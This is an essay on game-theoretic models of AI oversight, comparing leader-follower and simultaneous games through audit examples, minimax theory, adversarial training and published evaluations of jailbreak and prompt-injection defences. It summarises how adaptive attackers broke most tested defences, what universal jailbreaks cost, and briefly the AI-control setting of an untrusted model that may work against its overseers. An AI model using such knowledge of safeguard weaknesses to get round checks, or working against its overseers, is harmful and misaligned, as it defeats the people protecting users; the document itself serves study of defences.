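# Does the order of moves matter when AI oversight is modelled as a game?

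## Who moves first: two meanings, and the game theory needed

People who build AI systems also have to check them, so they test a model before release, filter what it produces and audit some of its work. Research on AI safety calls this oversight, and much of it treats oversight as a game in the mathematical sense, meaning a situation in which each side's best choice depends on what the other side does. One side is the overseer, who checks, tests or restricts the system and may be a person, a developer or a model that the developer already trusts. The other side is either the AI system or an outsider trying to misuse it. Any such game must specify who settles on a strategy first and whether the other side sees that strategy before responding, but papers often leave this unstated.

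In February 2025 the AI developer Anthropic gave the public a week to break one of its safeguards, a set of trained filters called classifiers that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people tried, over more than 300,000 exchanges and roughly 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout so that participants could look for weaknesses in that particular version.

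The developer moved first and could not change the classifiers afterwards, while the participants moved second and had a week of replies from the finished system to learn from. Anthropic points out that in a real deployment it could watch for suspicious traffic and update the classifiers when somebody found a way past them. Something close to that happened in 2026, after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government put export controls on the model on June 12, and the company suspended access for everyone. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the decision to Amazon's reported discovery of a way past the model's safeguards. Anthropic restored access on July 1, after working with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts.

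"The defender moves first" describes the February demonstration well. For Fable 5, it describes only three days of a longer exchange, which is probably better modelled as a repeated game, in which the same players meet again and react to what happened before. Neither side moves first when a developer trains a safeguard and an artificial attacker together, adjusting both as training goes on.

### Players, strategies and solutions

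A game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. When a trained model is a player, its payoff is usually the reward or loss the developer used to train it. Calling the model a player then means only that training has pushed its behaviour towards a better score, not that the model wants a better score.

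A strategy is a complete rule for what a player will do in every situation. A trained model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, fix this rule. A player with a pure strategy picks one course of action, while a player with a mixed strategy picks at random with fixed probabilities, as when an overseer audits one task in ten. A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does.

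In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models attacks on a language model this way: a successful attack is worth 1 to the attacker and −1 to the defender, and every other outcome is worth 0 to both. Games without that restriction are called general-sum, and an oversight game can easily be one. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proposes a model that subtracts spending on testing and repair from the defender's payoff, and the effort of searching from the attacker's. The money the defender spends on testing does not go to the attacker, so the payoffs do not sum to zero. The distinction matters here because, by the minimax theorem, the order of commitment makes no difference in finite two-player zero-sum games once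 players may randomise.

To solve a game is to say which strategies the players will end up with, and the right notion of a solution depends on who sees what. If the players choose without seeing each other's choice, the game is simultaneous and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Write *x* and *y* for the strategies of two players and *u*₁ and *u*₂ for their payoffs. The pair (*x*\*, *y*\*) is a Nash equilibrium if

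*u*₁(*x*\*, *y*\*) ≥ *u*₁(*x*, *y*\*) for every *x*, and *u*₂(*x*\*, *y*\*) ≥ *u*₂(*x*\*, *y*) for every *y*.

If one player commits to a strategy and the other sees the commitment before choosing, the game is a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game. The follower plays a best response, BR(*x*), to the leader's strategy *x*. The leader foresees this and picks the *x* that maximizes *u*₁(*x*, BR(*x*)). The leader can exploit the way the follower's strategy changes with *x*, whereas the Nash condition holds the other player's strategy *y*\* fixed while the first player considers switching.

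### One game, three payoffs

A small example shows how much this can be worth. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) uses a game with two strategies for each player, and *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) works through the same game more slowly. The original game is abstract, but its payoffs fit an audit. The row player is an overseer who either skips the audit or carries it out, and the column player either shirks or works. The overseer's payoff comes first in each cell.

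| | Shirk | Work |
|---|---|---|
| **Skip** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Audit** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

An audit always lowers the overseer's payoff by 1, and completed work always raises it by 2. The column player does better by shirking if the overseer doesn't audit and by working if the overseer does.

Suppose first that both players choose at the same time. The overseer does better by skipping whatever the column player does, getting 1 instead of 0 if the column player shirks and 3 instead of 2 if the column player works. So the overseer skips, and the column player, who expects this, shirks to get 1 instead of 0. Skip and shirk is the only Nash equilibrium, and the overseer gets 1.

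Now suppose the overseer commits publicly before the column player chooses. Committing to skip changes nothing, since the column player still shirks. But if the overseer commits to audit, the column player gets 1 for working and 0 for shirking, so it works and the overseer gets 2. The overseer does better by committing to the strategy that looked worse in every column of the table. The commitment must be binding, however. Conitzer stresses that an announcement alone would fail, because once the column player has decided to work, the overseer could skip the audit and get 3, and a column player who expects that will shirk.

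The overseer can do better still by committing to a mixture. Let *p* be the probability of skipping. Shirking then pays the column player *p* on average and working pays 1 − *p*, so the column player works as long as *p* is below one half. While the column player works, the overseer's average payoff is

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*,

which rises with *p*. Skipping 49 times in a hundred yields 2.49, and skipping 499 times in a thousand yields 2.499. At exactly one half the column player gets 0.5 either way and has no reason to prefer working to shirking. If the column player works, the overseer gets 2.5; if not, the overseer gets 0.5.

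Here the theory needs a tie-breaking rule. The usual rule is that an indifferent follower chooses what the leader would like, which gives this game its answer of 2.5. Korzhyk and colleagues explain that the rule is there only to make the best commitment well defined. Without it, the overseer could get as close to 2.5 as it liked but not reach it, and in practice it would audit slightly more than half the time. If it instead skipped the audit 51 times in a hundred, the follower would shirk and the overseer would get only 0.51.

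The column player sees the probability of an audit but not the outcome of each draw. If the overseer tossed a coin in public and then committed to whichever strategy came up, the column player would shirk after one result and work after the other, and the overseer would average 1.5. Conitzer makes the general point that randomising over what to commit to can never beat the best pure commitment, which here is worth 2. To get the full 2.5, the overseer has to publish the audit rate and keep each day's draw secret. The column player must also see that rate clearly, since even slight noise in the observation can change the result. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, says that a player does not count as a leader if the follower cannot observe its policy.

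The same monograph analyses a version of this game in which every payoff to the leader is 1 higher. The leader gets 2 from simultaneous play, 3 from committing to the second pure strategy, and 3.5 from committing to the best mixture. A deterministic commitment therefore captures two thirds of the gain, so the monograph is wrong to conclude that it captures none. This matters for AI because a developer who freezes a model's weights has made a commitment, and with these payoffs even a wholly predictable commitment benefits the leader.

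The audit game also shows what a subgame-perfect equilibrium adds. If the overseer first chooses openly between skipping and auditing, the column player's strategy must specify a response to each. One such strategy is to shirk regardless. The overseer's best response to that strategy is to skip, and the column player's best response to skipping is to shirk. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Yet it rests on an empty threat, because if the overseer did audit, the column player would lose by shirking. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires each player to respond optimally even in situations that equilibrium play never reaches. This rules out the threat and leaves the outcome in which the overseer audits and the column player works.

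Conitzer shows that commitment to a mixed strategy can be modelled the same way, using a larger game whose first move is to choose a probability. So a reader cannot tell from the label "subgame-perfect" who committed first, because that depends on what the modeller counted as a move.

### Order of commitment and order of messages

A "move" can mean choosing a whole strategy or taking one action after strategies are in place, so there are two separate orders. The order of commitment is the order in which players fix their strategies, and it includes whether later players see the earlier choices. The order of messages is who speaks or acts first within one episode, once the strategies are fixed.

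In a jailbreak attempt, someone writes a prompt meant to get a model to ignore its safety training. The attacker acts first, because the prompt comes before the model's reply, but the defender commits first. The developer finished training before the attacker wrote anything, and the finished weights already determined the model's reply, or the probabilities of different replies, to every possible prompt. Replying second helps the defender because the reply can depend on the prompt. But committing first exposes the defender, because an attacker can try one prompt after another on the same fixed model and keep whatever works. In a real case, the side that commits second is the one that could still change its rule after studying the other's.

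Papers often mix up the two orders, or describe one in words that suggest the other. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) calls red teaming a sequential game because the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender reads it before choosing a reply, which is the order of messages. Wen and colleagues therefore look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender has the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker would not be expected to send. Such a defender could safely commit first, but a real network has gaps, and an attacker who arrives after training can look for them. The order of prompt and reply does not match the training procedure either, since Wen and colleagues freeze each model in turn while they update the other.

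Han and Zhu switch between the two meanings within one paper. Their introduction describes the defender as a leader who commits to a safety policy and anticipates the attacker's best response, so the commitment is to a whole strategy. In their formal model, the defender commits to a single reply in each round, and the attacker reads it and writes the next prompt. This inconsistency probably does little harm to the mathematics, since the payoffs are zero-sum, but it means that their "leader" differs from the one in Majumdar and Chavan, who draw the contrast themselves. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, the defender buys capacity for testing and repair before the attacker decides how hard to search, and individual prompts and replies are not moves.

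In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state explicitly that playing first means choosing one's weights first. The exchange of messages is separate and stays the same throughout. One network sends a message, and the other reads it and decides. The network that reads the message can therefore still commit to its weights first, and they compare the results when it does and when it does not.

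### Five settings

The networks in that paper are trained as provers and verifiers. A powerful but untrusted prover argues for an answer, and a weaker, trusted verifier decides whether to accept it. Training rewards the verifier for being right and the prover for getting its answer accepted, whether or not it is true. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, so the prover sends coordinates and the verifier checks that spot. Anil and colleagues want the check to be complete, meaning that the prover can get true claims accepted, and sound, meaning that it cannot get false ones accepted.

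In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. Researchers hope that an opponent can point out the flaw in a false argument, which would let the judge settle questions too hard to answer alone.

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone else does. People can do it, as in Anthropic's demonstration, or a developer can train one model to write attacks and another to withstand them, as Wen and colleagues do. Cases differ in what the developer then does with the failures and whether the attackers get another try.

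Adversarial training is the broader technique of training a model on inputs or conditions that an adversary picks to make it fail. The order of commitment depends on the training schedule. Garrido-Merchán classes the training as a leader-follower game with the model as leader if the adversary trains to convergence before each model update, and as a simultaneous game if the two update at the same rate.

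Developers may use an untrusted model, one that does useful work but that they cannot vouch for. A person or a trusted model checks some of its output, and the developer plans these checks on the assumption that the model may be working against them. This approach is called AI control. The audit game is a simplified version of this setting in which audits never miss anything.

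## The case that the overseer moves first

A patient attacker can keep probing a finished safeguard for the input it handles worst, so the safeguard's average performance is a poor guide to what will happen.

The argument is that the developer fixes the safeguard before anyone attacks it, and the attacker can find out how it works and then plays a best response. The overseer is therefore the leader in this game, and moving first is a disadvantage. The developer should judge the safeguard only by its worst-case guarantee, meaning the result the developer can be sure of whatever the attacker does.

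Game theory also shows that, with a suitable rule for ties, a leader who can randomise does at least as well by committing first as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. People who say that the overseer moves first may have either idea in mind, and the two ideas lead to different advice.

### From ciphers to image classifiers

The assumption that the attacker knows the system comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. An army can change a key more easily than it can replace a system issued to thousands of people. The overseer in the audit game similarly published its audit rate but hid each day's draw.

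Modern cryptographers define security in terms of the attacker's best response. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such a definition typically covers every possible attacker within some limit on computation. A cipher does not meet it just by resisting the attacks people have tried.

Machine learning researchers came to the same idea through image classifiers. A change to an image that is too small for a person to notice can make a neural network give the wrong label. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and colleagues published a way to train against such changes, which became a standard form of adversarial training. Write *θ* for the network's weights, *x* for an image, *y* for its correct label and *L* for the loss, a number that is high when the network does badly. Training then tries to solve

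min over *θ* of E[ max over *x*′ of *L*(*θ*, *x*′, *y*) ],

where *x*′ ranges over all images within a small distance *ε* of *x*, and E is the average over images and their labels.

Ordinary training would minimise the loss on *x* itself. In this formula, the inner maximum replaces each image with the nearby version on which this particular network does worst, and the outer minimum picks the weights that make the resulting average loss lowest. The developer is the leader here, because the attacker's choice of *x*′ depends on *θ* and the developer chooses the weights expecting that response. If the developer instead trained on a stored collection of altered images, the attacker would have committed first, and the network might learn to resist only those images.

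Gao, Liu and Yu (2022) develop this reading in full in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*. They point out that earlier proofs of a Nash equilibrium let the players choose from probability distributions, whereas a developer normally trains one network of a fixed size, in which case the simultaneous game has no equilibrium. They prove that when the network is the leader, a solution exists and is also the solution of the formula above. If loss is measured by the margin between the highest score for a wrong label and the score for the right one, this solution classifies more images correctly under attack than any other network of the same structure. That network may still be a poor one, and actual training may not find it.

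Training can only approximate the inner maximum, and the resulting robustness depends heavily on how good the approximation is. Nasr and colleagues observe that training image models on precomputed or weak attacks has repeatedly failed once attackers adapted. Meaningful robustness has come only from searching for new attacks during training, and it covers only the kinds of attack included in that search.

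The inner maximum is much harder to approximate for text than for images. The formula limits an image attacker to changes of size *ε*, but someone attacking a language model can write anything, and a small change in wording can change the reply unpredictably. Nobody can compute a maximum over all possible prompts. Researchers instead estimate it by attacking the model as hard as they can, and a weak attack makes the defence look better than it is.

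### When attackers adapt

To test how large that error had become, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences for language models and reported the results in October 2025. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for somebody else. They included extra wording in the model's instructions, further training, separate filters and checks that rely on a secret. The original papers reported near-zero attack success for most of the defences, but had tested them with fixed lists of attacks or fairly weak automated attacks that weren't tailored to the defence.

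For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack method they thought most likely to work, adapted it to that defence and ran it with a large amount of computing power. Attack success rose above 90% for most of the 12 defences. One defence that had let through 2% of the attacks in a standard benchmark let through 96%, while a more resistant filter let through 71%. They also held an online competition with over 500 participants. On a subset of cases used for direct comparison, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants, taken together, succeeded every time. Each test followed the original paper's own procedure, so the figures show the change for each defence but are not comparable between defences.

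Most studies from 2026 also found a gap, though its size varies widely. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate websites for a user. The attacker knew each defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and had at most ten rounds to revise an attack. Attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots and across 11 for agents that also read a list of the page's elements. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. On one small model, the highest success rate against each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

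Leading commercial models do better, but they also fail mainly against attackers who adapt. The Italian research institute AI4I (2026) found that fixed attacks hardly ever worked on two Anthropic models, while its strongest adaptive search got harmful answers from Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of requests and from Fable 5 on 6.1%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. These rates are per attempt, so they look much lower than the share of cases that a long search eventually breaks. Successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate, about one in every 200 attempts even for the strongest model.

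Some fixed defences did hold. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds against nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before it reached the user, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the model in that test was guarding embedded secrets, which are much easier to check for than harmful advice.

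Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested a related idea: fixed rules outside the model decide which actions an agent may take. The rules cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This adaptive attack was weak, because a follower playing a best response can always reuse the old attack and so should never do worse than 4.2%. Narisetty and colleagues call the result one small data point, from a weak model and a single attack template.

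More recently, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited Anthropic's own documentation in reporting that no attack on Opus 5 browser agents succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a failure rate of about 2%, and attackers do not choose scenarios at random.

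All of this is consistent with the formula. The second mover picks the best available attack, but moving second is worth little if the defence leaves no good attack. Because the overseer commits first, the defence is measured by its worst case, which can still be good.

### Attackers with budgets

Real attackers have limited money, time and skill. Nasr and colleagues set these limits aside because they wanted to know whether each defence works at all, rather than how much effort it takes to break. They accept a defence as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, as with a good cipher, but not if a cluster of ordinary processors can break it in a day.

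In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or hacking. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all domains. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the cost of a single jailbreak as well as the average cost of all those found, because an attacker may need only one and many of the hundreds found could be minor variants of each other.

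The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also finds large differences in effort. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other, but AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. So the worst case over all attackers can stay bad for years while the worst case over attackers with $1,000 improves a great deal. The second figure is useful to a developer mainly concerned with casual misuse. It is less reassuring where one success could be catastrophic, since any organised group can afford $14,000. FAR.AI also assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

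Assuming that the attacker knows the defence makes less difference than one might expect. One of the 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* relies on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt. Automated search got past it 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge, so secrecy lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points for that defence on that model. Most of the search's success came from being able to try attacks and observe the results.

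Public tests can also give attackers too much information. Dziemian and colleagues showed participants the whole conversation leading up to the attack and the exact action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to discover or guess both, so the researchers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack.

### Why committing can pay

So far the overseer has committed to one fixed defence. An opponent can exploit this, just as a player who announces rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose to paper. Conitzer notes that announcing a one-third chance of each move does not put the player at a disadvantage, because the opponent cannot exploit the information.

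In games that are not zero-sum, such an announcement can help the player who makes it, as it did in the audit game. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) prove in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The same is true for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends a move to each player and neither gains by ignoring the advice.

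The proof has the leader commit to its own strategy from any Nash equilibrium. The follower's equilibrium strategy is then still a best response. If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, the leader gets at least its equilibrium payoff, and another commitment may give it more. If the follower breaks ties some other way, the leader's payoff may lie anywhere in an interval. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) show that this interval compares favourably with the range of equilibrium payoffs, and they say it is a single number in most games.

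The theorem covers games with two players. Von Stengel and Zamir report that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more. AI oversight often involves a developer, a model and several unrelated outsiders, so the result does not automatically apply.

Security agencies have used this kind of commitment for years. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender with too few patrols or inspectors to cover every target commits to a random schedule. An attacker who has watched long enough to learn the probabilities then chooses one target. To find the best schedule, a program considers each target in turn and finds the schedule that is best for the defender among those that make that target the attacker's best response. It then picks the best of these schedules. Conitzer points out that this takes polynomial time, while nobody knows an equally efficient way to find a Nash equilibrium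 in general two-player games.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) lists Los Angeles International Airport, the US Federal Air Marshals Service and the US Coast Guard among the users, and puts the savings to the US government at over $100 million. Milind Tambe, one of the paper's co-authors, helped build the Coast Guard system, so the savings figure is not independent.

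Kim and colleagues propose allocating AI auditing in the same way. Before training a model on human feedback, a developer could randomise which feedback it rechecks, in case some of the people supplying it are trying to corrupt the model. An auditor could divide reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law. A company that runs several models could decide which model handles which task, expecting attackers to look for the tasks assigned to the weakest model. Kim and colleagues report no experiments. The strategic players in their framework are mostly people and institutions, and they say it need not treat the AI model as an agent.

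Kim and colleagues remark in the preprint that the attacker must act first in the feedback case, since nobody can audit feedback before someone has submitted it. The defender still leads, because it commits to an auditing policy before the attacker decides what to corrupt.

### What the leader has to know

A small invented example shows where the advantage comes from and how it can go wrong. On any given day an organisation can review either medical tasks or coding tasks, and a review stops any attack in that area. An attack that gets through costs the organisation 2 in medicine and 1 in coding. The attacker knows how often the organisation reviews each area but not which one it will review today. One possible attacker wants to do as much harm as possible, and so gains whatever the organisation loses. Another gains 1 from a successful attack in medicine and 3 from one in coding. A failed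 attack is worth nothing to either. The organisation's average loss is then:

| Days spent reviewing medicine | Attacker wants maximum harm | Attacker prefers coding |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 1 | 1 |
| Two in three | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 26 in 100 | 1.48 | 0.26 |

If the organisation always reviews medicine, either attacker goes for coding and succeeds. If it instead reviews medicine two days in three, its average loss from an attack is 0.67, whichever area the attacker chooses. The organisation can work out this schedule from its own losses alone, and that average holds whatever the attacker wants.

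The schedule in the last row depends on knowing what the attacker prefers. An attacker who prefers coding expects 0.74 from attacking medicine and 0.78 from attacking coding, and so still chooses coding, where the organisation now stops 74% of attacks. In the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game against this attacker, the organisation would lose 0.67, so committing first cuts its loss by more than half. But if the organisation has misjudged the attacker, who in fact wants to do as much harm as possible, the attacker will choose medicine and the average loss will be 1.48, which is worse than if the organisation had reviewed medicine every day.

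Conitzer's procedure for the worst case needs only the leader's payoffs, while the one for the best commitment also needs the follower's. An agency protecting an airport can make a reasonable guess at what an attacker values, but Kim and colleagues list estimating payoffs among the main open problems for AI auditing, along with colluding attackers and data that change over time. In their evaluation and deployment proposals, the "attacker" may also stand for uncertainty about where a model will fail. That uncertainty does not respond to an audit schedule, so only the worst-case schedule makes sense.

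Kim and colleagues defend the leader-follower model as a cautious choice, arguing that a policy that works when its details partly leak will probably work when they do not. That is true of the two-in-three schedule but not of the schedule in the last row, which works only when the attacker has seen the probabilities. An attacker who prefers coding but has not seen them might assume that coding is well guarded and attack medicine, again at an average cost of 1.48.

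The leader also needs enough power to commit. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* studies leaders who can commit only to certain sets of actions. If those sets divide the leader's options into separate intervals, its payoff lies between what it would get from simultaneous play and from full commitment. With other sets, the leader can do worse than its worst payoff from simultaneous play. An overseer that can promise only some kinds of audit therefore cannot assume that a partial promise is better than none.

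A further difficulty is that an attacker who fails can often send the same prompt again, so the randomness usually present in a language model's replies is a weaker defence than a random patrol schedule. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: 4.7% succeeded at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred, about 13 times the first-attempt rate. If each attempt had had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 99% would have succeeded by the hundredth, so some cases must be much harder than others.

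Randomising protects the overseer from an attacker who gets one try, and it deters an attacker who has something to lose. A developer that catches someone corrupting its feedback data can stop using that person's work, so even occasional audits may be enough of a deterrent. But someone who fails to jailbreak a public chatbot loses only a few minutes if they can open another account. Against that attacker, the developer again has the disadvantage of moving first and has to improve the worst case itself.

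## The case that the order makes no difference

In a zero-sum game one can write down exactly how much a player loses by moving first, and in many games it is nothing.

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the overseer's payoff when the overseer plays *x* and the attacker plays *y*. The attacker wants this number to be low. An overseer who commits first expects the worst reply to each strategy and picks the strategy whose worst case is best. If the attacker commits first, the overseer can reply to whatever the attacker chose. The two results always stand in the same relation:

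max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

The left side is the overseer's payoff from moving first, and the right side is its payoff from moving second. For any overseer strategy *x*′ and attacker strategy *y*′, the overseer's worst payoff from *x*′ is no higher than its payoff from *x*′ against *y*′, which is no higher than its payoff from the best reply to *y*′. The inequality follows because this holds for every pair, including the *x*′ with the highest worst-case payoff and the *y*′ whose best reply gives the overseer the least. So in a zero-sum game neither player does worse by moving second than by moving first, provided they find their best response.

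The difference between the two sides is called the duality gap. If it is zero, neither player can gain from the order of moves, as Pydi and Jog (2022) note in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the gap is always zero in a two-player zero-sum game if each player has finitely many pure strategies and both may randomise. This result is the minimax theorem, and the number that both sides equal is called the value of the game.

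### Two logs, one check

Suppose an intruder tampers with one of two logs, and the overseer has time to check only one. A check always reveals tampering. The overseer's payoff is 1 for catching the intruder and 0 otherwise, and the intruder's payoff is the negative of that. The overseer's chance of success is then:

| | Overseer commits first | Intruder commits first |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither may randomise** | 0 | 1 |
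| **Both may randomise** | ½ | ½ |

In the top row, an overseer who always checks log A catches nothing, because the intruder knows this and tampers with log B. If instead the intruder always tampers with the same log and the overseer knows this, the overseer catches the intruder every time. The duality gap is 1, the largest possible value.

Suppose the overseer checks log A with probability *p* and the intruder tampers with it with probability *q*. The chance of a catch is then *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). If *p* is one half, the chance is one half for every *q*, so the intruder gains nothing from knowing *p*. Likewise, the overseer gains nothing from knowing *q* if the intruder sets *q* to one half. An overseer who uses an uneven mixture does worse. If she checks log A 60% of the time, intruders who know this will all choose log B, and she will catch only 40% of them.

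Only the player who commits first needs to randomise. If the overseer tosses a fair coin, the intruder can always pick log A. As in the audit game, the player who moves second sees the other side's probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. An overseer who could see which log the intruder had touched would catch every intruder, but that would be a different game, in which the check can depend on the intruder's action. A real overseer reads the logs after the tampering, but checking later doesn't help without some clue about where to look.

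The equality also doesn't determine how good the result is. With a hundred logs and one check, the overseer catches one intruder in a hundred under either order.

Von Neumann's theorem requires opposed payoffs, the freedom to randomise, and suitable strategy sets. Finite sets are suitable, but infinite ones may not be. If two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, randomising does not help whoever commits first, because the other player can always name a number large enough to win almost every time. Later theorems cover many infinite games, but each has its own conditions. A neural network's weights can take infinitely many values, so someone has to check that the conditions hold.

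### Classifiers without an equilibrium

In adversarial training, the developer commits to a classifier first. If the order is reversed, the attacker has to choose the alterations before seeing the classifier. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) asked whether this game has an equilibrium when neither side randomises.

Their game has two labels, and the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering images, which may stand for limited computing power or the risk of detection. They prove that the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The attacker alters only images close enough to the boundary between the two labels to be pushed across it. This moves the images that belong in a strip beside the boundary out of it, so the best classifier for the altered data gives that strip the other label. That shifts the boundary,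 and the old attack is no longer the best one. Adversarial training can repeat this cycle without ever settling.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that the duality gap is always greater than zero, and therefore that an attack made to work on every classifier is always weaker than one tailored to a single classifier. But the lack of an equilibrium is not enough to prove a gap, because a game without an equilibrium can still have no gap if each player can get as close as it likes to the value but no strategy reaches it.

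The claim that deterministic classifiers have no equilibrium is true of one plausible attacker, but it can fail if the attacker's penalty is removed, which is only a slight change. Pinot and colleagues point out that a trivial equilibrium can exist without the penalty. If the two classes form overlapping bell curves on a line, the attacker can push every point towards the boundary, including points where this achieves nothing, and the best boundary stays where it was. Pydi and Jog prove a far more general result for an attacker who faces no penalty. With two labels, and a developer free to assign any region of the input space to either label, the gap is zero even though the classifier is deterministic. In ordinary Euclidean space, an exact equilibrium also exists.

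When the attacker does face a penalty, Pinot and colleagues show that a random mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. They take a classifier, work out the best attack on it, add a second classifier that is the best reply to that attack, and choose between the two at random for each image. An attack that fools one tends to fail on the other. In their example, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Adversarial training blocks five of them but allows four new ones, which leaves seven. With an even mixture, two of the old attacks still always work, the other six work half the time, and three new ones work half the time, for an average of 6.5.

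On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their mixture classified 55% of images correctly under an attack designed for it, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Such figures call for caution, because *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) reports that later work found existing methods for building random mixtures more vulnerable than their inventors had claimed.

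### Letting both sides randomise

Pinot and colleagues let only the developer randomise. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) also let the attacker randomise, and they begin with an example small enough to check by hand. Half the data points lie at 0 and are labelled "minus". The other half are labelled "plus" and are split equally between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The developer has two classifiers. One calls a point "plus" only if it is left of −½, and the other only if it is right of +½.

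Either classifier on its own gets every point wrong under attack. If the developer chooses between them by coin toss, the attacker can still fool both on the "plus" points by moving them to 0. But each point that starts at 0 can fool only one of the two classifiers, whether the attacker moves it left or right, so the error rate falls from 1 to ¾. If the attacker always moved those points right and the developer knew it, the developer could use the first classifier alone and cut the error rate to ½. If the attacker also tosses a coin to choose the direction, the developer has nothing to exploit, and the two coin tosses form an equilibrium.

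Meunier and colleagues prove that, in general, there is no gap once both sides can randomise. The developer chooses a probability distribution over classifiers, and the attacker chooses a distribution over altered data that moves no point further than the limit. The average loss is then linear in each player's distribution, just as the chance of a catch in the log example was linear in *p* and in *q*. The attacker's set of options is also convex and compact, which roughly means that it has no dents, holes or missing edges. An extended minimax theorem requires these properties. The loss must also be bounded and must not jump in the wrong direction as an image changes, and the plain count of errors meets both conditions for ordinary networks.

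In general, the theorem guarantees only approximate equilibria, in which the developer can get as close to the value as desired. An exact equilibrium requires further conditions on the set of classifiers. Meunier and colleagues also show that the gap is zero without randomising if the loss is a convex function of the classifier's parameters and the set of parameters is convex. This result is of limited use because other researchers have proved that no convex loss is a good substitute for counting errors under attack.

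### A deployed model is usually one network

A developer who releases a single fixed network has played a pure strategy, so the theorem for mixtures does not cover this case. This is true even if training is random. Suppose a developer trains ten networks and releases one at random. An attacker who can query the released network will respond to that network and not to the odds of the draw, just as the column player in the audit game responded to the result of a coin tossed in public.

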